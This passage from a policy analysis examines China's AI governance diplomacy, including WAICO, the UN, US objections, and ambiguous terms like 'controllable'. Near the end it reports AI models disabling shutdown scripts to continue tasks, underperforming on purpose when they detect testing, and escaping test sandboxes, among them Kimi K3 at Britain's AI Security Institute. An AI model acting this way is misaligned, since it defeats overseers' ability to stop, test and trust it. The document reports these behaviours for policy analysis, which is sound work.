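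WAICO's defenders reply that it offers practical help, while the UN mostly offers discussion. In *Beyond competition* (People's Daily, 2026), Herve Azoulay of the Silk Road Business School in France points to the 5,000 training places that China has promised developing countries over five years. China also plans AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. The head of a digital economy institute in Singapore told Xinhua that the signing moved AI governance from principles towards practical cooperation. The same interviewee warned that global governance may create a new inequality if it deals only with risk without building poorer countries' capacity.

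This reply is partly right. Guterres said in Shanghai that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated, and that developing countries receive very little of the investment in AI. China has models, engineers and money to offer. But the UN also does practical work. Jiang and Jiang cite a UN count of 729 AI projects across 53 of its bodies. Nearly 100 countries have completed, begun or planned an assessment of their readiness for AI with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-backed training network. Guterres has also promised recommendations for a global AI fund.

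It is also unclear how much of the practical cooperation depends on WAICO. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor in Shanghai, also writing in People's Daily, gives the example of Kenyan farmers who use crop-monitoring systems developed with Chinese teams. He published this four days after the signing, so the project must have begun without WAICO. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO is, on present evidence, mostly "an institutionalized container" for work China already does with individual countries.

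Guterres seems untroubled by WAICO. He attended the signing and called it the "natural development" of the Initiative. His support deserves some weight, since he has more reason than most to object to a rival to the UN. But he was also a guest in Shanghai and was asking China to back his network and fund, so he had little to gain from criticizing WAICO.

### The American objection and smaller groups

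The United States objects to the UN's role itself. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the same September 2025 Security Council meeting as Ma. Jiang and Jiang report that Kratsios said the United States firmly opposed any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under centralized control and global governance. They say the Trump administration sees centralized UN governance as an obstacle to innovation and to the spread of American values.

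The objection to centralized control does not really apply to China's proposal, since the Dialogue and the panel have no power over any company or government, and Ma asked for none. But Ma explicitly wanted a worldwide framework with common standards, so the objection to global governance does apply. An American official could also reasonably doubt that such a framework would remain voluntary. Magliveras already imagines the panel drafting a legal instrument with WAICO's work as one of its cornerstones.

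The alternative is for smaller groups of like-minded countries to make rules among themselves. These groups can move faster than the UN's 193 members and go further into difficult subjects because their interests and values are closer. Jiang and Jiang concede most of this. In one example from their account, the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, agreed the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, later drew on them.

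The United States has been building groups of this kind. It launched Pax Silica with six partners in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, and the group had 25 signatories by September 2026, according to The Next Web. A separate American document, the AI Opportunity Statement, drew 35 signatories in June. The State Department then drafted a letter warning those governments against joining initiatives that duplicate each other, arguing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft does not name China or WAICO, and it had not been sent when The Next Web described it.

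The weakness of small groups is that their decisions affect countries that had no part in making them. Jiang and Jiang also fear that technologically advanced countries will lose interest in the UN if they can get what they want elsewhere. They count the EU, the OECD and the G7 among the UN's competitors, but leave out WAICO, whose 38 signatories amount to about a fifth of the UN's membership.

The charge of duplication is a problem for China too. Yao and colleagues note that in July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, including China, opposed fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and placed the UN at its centre. Later that month, Ma praised the BRICS statement in the same speech in which he promoted a new organization.

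### Why China prefers the UN

Outside analysts mostly attribute China's support for the UN to its influence there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the UN as a body that China "increasingly believes it can control". It expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members before coordinating their positions at the UN. On this view, WAICO would complement the UN, as Ma promised, but mainly by giving China a ready group of supporters. Blablová likewise expects WAICO to provide a "standing constituency" for China's UN positions, along with more partners and new openings for Chinese AI.

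"Control" is probably too strong a word, because China had to accept softer language on AI to get its own capacity-building resolution through the General Assembly, and other members can reject its proposals. Caster is more precise in saying that China favours the parts of the UN system in which governments decide, rather than forums such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role. That preference fits the Initiative, under which the equal right to AI belongs to countries.

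Jiang and Jiang see the same growth in influence and approve of it. They write that China's weight in the main channel keeps increasing through its contributions to key texts and its support for UN institutions. They attribute this to shared values, saying that China and the UN both want AI that puts people first and benefits everyone. Their study has state research funding and ends with advice on how China should strengthen the UN's role, so it is not a neutral test of Beijing's motives. But they also describe the UN's failings, which shows that they are not simply repeating the official line.

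The choice of forum may matter less than either side assumes. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's governance proposals would gain little support without the country's impressive models, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the 2026 WAIC. Blablová thinks that Chinese norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. According to Jiang and Jiang, the United States similarly wants other countries to adopt American products and standards until American AI becomes the global benchmark, which would not require a UN vote.

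## People-centred AI, safety and human control

Ma gave his fullest statement on AI rules at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before he set out the five principles. According to the UN transcript, he made four points: AI should improve human well-being and respect "human dignity, rights and interests"; countries should share the technology and remove barriers to it; they should use it peacefully and keep it safe and controllable; and they should agree on common rules, with the UN in a central role.

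In his third point, about danger, Ma said that AI must remain under human control and that states should prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. He asked all countries, "major countries in particular", to be prudent with military AI, to avoid an arms race and misuse that could end in disaster. He also wanted the Council to pay attention to misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Most of this comes from the Initiative, but the warnings about autonomous weapons and an arms race do not.

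The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary reduced the third point to one sentence about "the bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability". In Chinese political language, a bottom line is a limit that nobody may cross. The summary omits autonomous weapons, the arms race and even human control, so anyone who relied on it would underestimate how much Ma said about the dangers of AI.

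Ma said the Council had an indispensable role in AI governance and in managing "non-traditional security risks", meaning threats other than conventional war between states, such as terrorism and organized crime. At the same meeting, Russia's representative doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and preferred specialized bodies open to all states. The UN's new Dialogue and panel exclude military AI, so governments have to discuss it elsewhere. China was more willing than Russia to do so in the Council.

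Ma was less specific than Guterres, who asked for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Guterres also wanted only humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Ma proposed no treaty or deadline and did not mention nuclear weapons. His wording on autonomous weapons is also narrow. A government could say that a human had intervened if an officer approved a list of targets in the morning and a drone chose among them all day.

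### The May 2025 speech

In *Developing AI for Good and for All* (2025), Ma told officials from developing countries at Tsinghua University that the Initiative called for "preventing the misuse and malicious use" of AI, trustworthy systems "that can be monitored and traced", and better laws and rules "to ensure that AI remains under human control".

The Initiative gives developers the duty to keep control of AI, but Ma connected that duty with laws and regulations, which governments make. He may only have been shortening the text for a brief speech, but the difference matters in practice because a developer can build a way to interrupt a model, while a government can only require one and punish companies that leave it out.

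Ma also left out the Initiative's call for a system of testing AI and grading its risks. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued at the 2024 WAIC, includes both, so a diplomatic text has room for them. The rest of his wording was standard. Eight months earlier, Wang Yi had promised at the UN that AI would be traceable and "always under human control", according to Global Times' *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony* (2024).

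### Three ambiguous terms

Ma used "people-centred" in different senses on consecutive days. At the Security Council, he used it for AI that respects human dignity and rights, and for clear lines of accountability. The next day, he used it for AI that "enables all countries to share in its benefits" and develop their economies. The Initiative leaves room for both meanings. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, AI must respect *renlei quanyi*, literally the rights and interests of humankind, which could mean those of each person or of humanity as a whole.

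The two meanings can conflict. A government that buys cheap AI and uses it to watch its critics may believe its country is sharing in the benefits, while those critics lose some of their rights. Ma did not say which meaning should take priority.

The second term is *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The Security Council interpreter said "safety and controllability" where the ministry's translator wrote "security and controllability". English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety, which means preventing a system from causing harm by accident, from security, which means protecting the system or a country from deliberate attack. The official translation of Xi's WAIC speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), renders *anquan* as "secure" in one passage and "safety and security" in another. Xi also used the word when he accused others of overstretching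 "national security".

China's main cybersecurity standards body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its list of *anquan* risks includes false answers, leaked data and models that resist shutdown, but also foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. Because of this ambiguity, a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean something that an American official would consider a trade dispute.

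"Controllable" is vague in a different way. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. The center's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) describes two sides of it: a system stops following set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. This description doesn't specify which people should have control.

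- **Operators.** The person or organization using a system can direct it, correct it and stop it. This is the natural reading of Ma's remark about autonomous weapons.
- **States.** A government can decide which systems companies may build and use. Ma's reference to laws and regulations in May fits this reading.
- **Humanity.** People in general keep the power to decide their own future, whatever AI becomes capable of. "Human control" suggests this reading, but Ma did not spell it out.

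Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a criminal may have complete control over a model and use it to attack a power grid. Similarly, a government may have full legal power over a company but no control over copies of its published model already running on thousands of private computers abroad.

### The risks Ma named

The table compares what Ma said about risk in his three speeches of May and September 2025.

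| Risk | 12 May, Tsinghua | 24 September, Security Council | 25 September, Global Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Misuse and malicious use in general | Terrorists, extremists and criminal networks | Not mentioned |
| Unequal development | A wider "intelligent gap" | The North–South AI divide | Governance reserved for wealthy nations |
| Hegemony and barriers | "Digital hegemony" | Decoupling, broken supply chains, overstretched national security | AI as an "instrument of hegemony" |
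| Military use | Not mentioned | Arms race, autonomous weapons | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | Laws to keep AI under human control | AI must remain under human control | Not mentioned |

Inequality and hegemony are the only risks Ma raised in all three speeches. He mentioned human control twice, but never described how people might lose it. He also did not propose tests before release, a duty to report accidents or limits on training the most capable models.

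Other speakers at the Security Council were more explicit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said nobody yet knows how to reliably control the most advanced AI. He warned that future systems could irreversibly escape human control and put all of humanity at risk. Britain's deputy prime minister, Lammy, said in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that superintelligence was "on the horizon". But Kratsios, speaking for the United States, listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that hold back progress.

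Ma sided with neither Bengio nor Kratsios. His call for human control is compatible with Bengio's warning, and unlike Kratsios, he did not dismiss the danger. But his speech does not show that he shared Bengio's concern, because a government worried only about autonomous weapons could have given it too.

Ambassador Zhang Jun had used more vivid language at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, when he said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to SCMP's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*. In a July 2026 speech, Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

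### What Chinese technical documents add

Chinese technical guidance had described a loss-of-control scenario a year before Ma spoke at the Security Council. The standards committee's first AI safety framework, from September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, thereby competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the second version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

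*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, reports that China released that second version on 15 September 2025. Ma addressed the Council nine days later, so the lack of a scenario in his speech cannot mean that Chinese officials had not thought of one.

The third version, from September 2026, covers behaviour that the AI industry has already reported. Some models have changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others have deliberately performed worse after detecting that they were being tested. Models trying to raise their test scores have also broken out of isolated environments and entered real outside systems. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity warns that such behaviour could let a model evade human intervention. It also wants people to watch for AI that improves itself faster than they can foresee or manage, and calls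 for research into common rules on catastrophic risks.

The framework also expands on the Initiative's brief reference to risk levels. It grades each risk by where people use the system, how widely they use it and how capable it is, then matches countermeasures to the grade. But it makes innovation the "first priority", which may help explain why Ma did not ask for limits on training.

The rules for AI agents are more practical. In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times. This is control as an operator would understand it, and an inspector could test at least part of it by checking whether a user can overrule the agent.

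### Principles without verification

Chinese officials can answer the charge of vagueness by saying that diplomatic speeches set principles, while domestic rules and technical standards contain the detail. Good evidence supports this. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice for the third version of the AI safety governance framework, describes the two earlier versions as putting the Initiative into practice. When a journalist asked about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also pointed to domestic laws and the new framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo wanted stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", but did not endorse a slowdown.

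This reply explains why Ma did not discuss shutdown scripts at the Security Council. It is less convincing as a reason for not naming the risk at all, because Xi named it in a few words in 2026. The reply also does not address verification. Bengio told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so AI agreements need technical means of checking compliance, in both software and hardware, but Ma proposed none. A foreign government cannot tell from the text of China's framework whether Chinese developers follow it.

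Outside checks on Chinese AI are limited. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside researchers auditing open models. Unlike the American developer Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Foreign researchers can also test Chinese models. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. Such tests can expose problems only in models that companies release.

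In October 2026, Wang Yi called on China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua. Neither government could rely on such rules without some form of verification.

### People-centred AI and control of information

The other main criticism is that China promotes people-centred AI abroad while the state controls information at home. Kratsios hinted at this in the Council when he warned that AI could "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering", though he named no country. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis of the second framework, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about loss of control alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

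China's appeal to its domestic rules weakens its case here. The third framework treats the output of "illegal information" as an *anquan* risk. Every country bans some material, such as instructions for fraud, but Chinese law also prohibits a good deal of political speech, so a model that answered a question about Chinese politics truthfully could count as unsafe. That is hard to reconcile with Ma's promise to respect individual dignity and rights. It conflicts less with his other definition of people-centred AI, which is about countries sharing the benefits and does not mention individual rights.

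These rules could also spread through WAICO. In its principle on international cooperation, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity names WAICO, but not the UN, as a platform for aligning technical standards. The rules could give WAICO's members the practical detail on agents and shutdown that Ma's speeches lack, but members would then have to decide whether to also adopt China's approach to illegal content.
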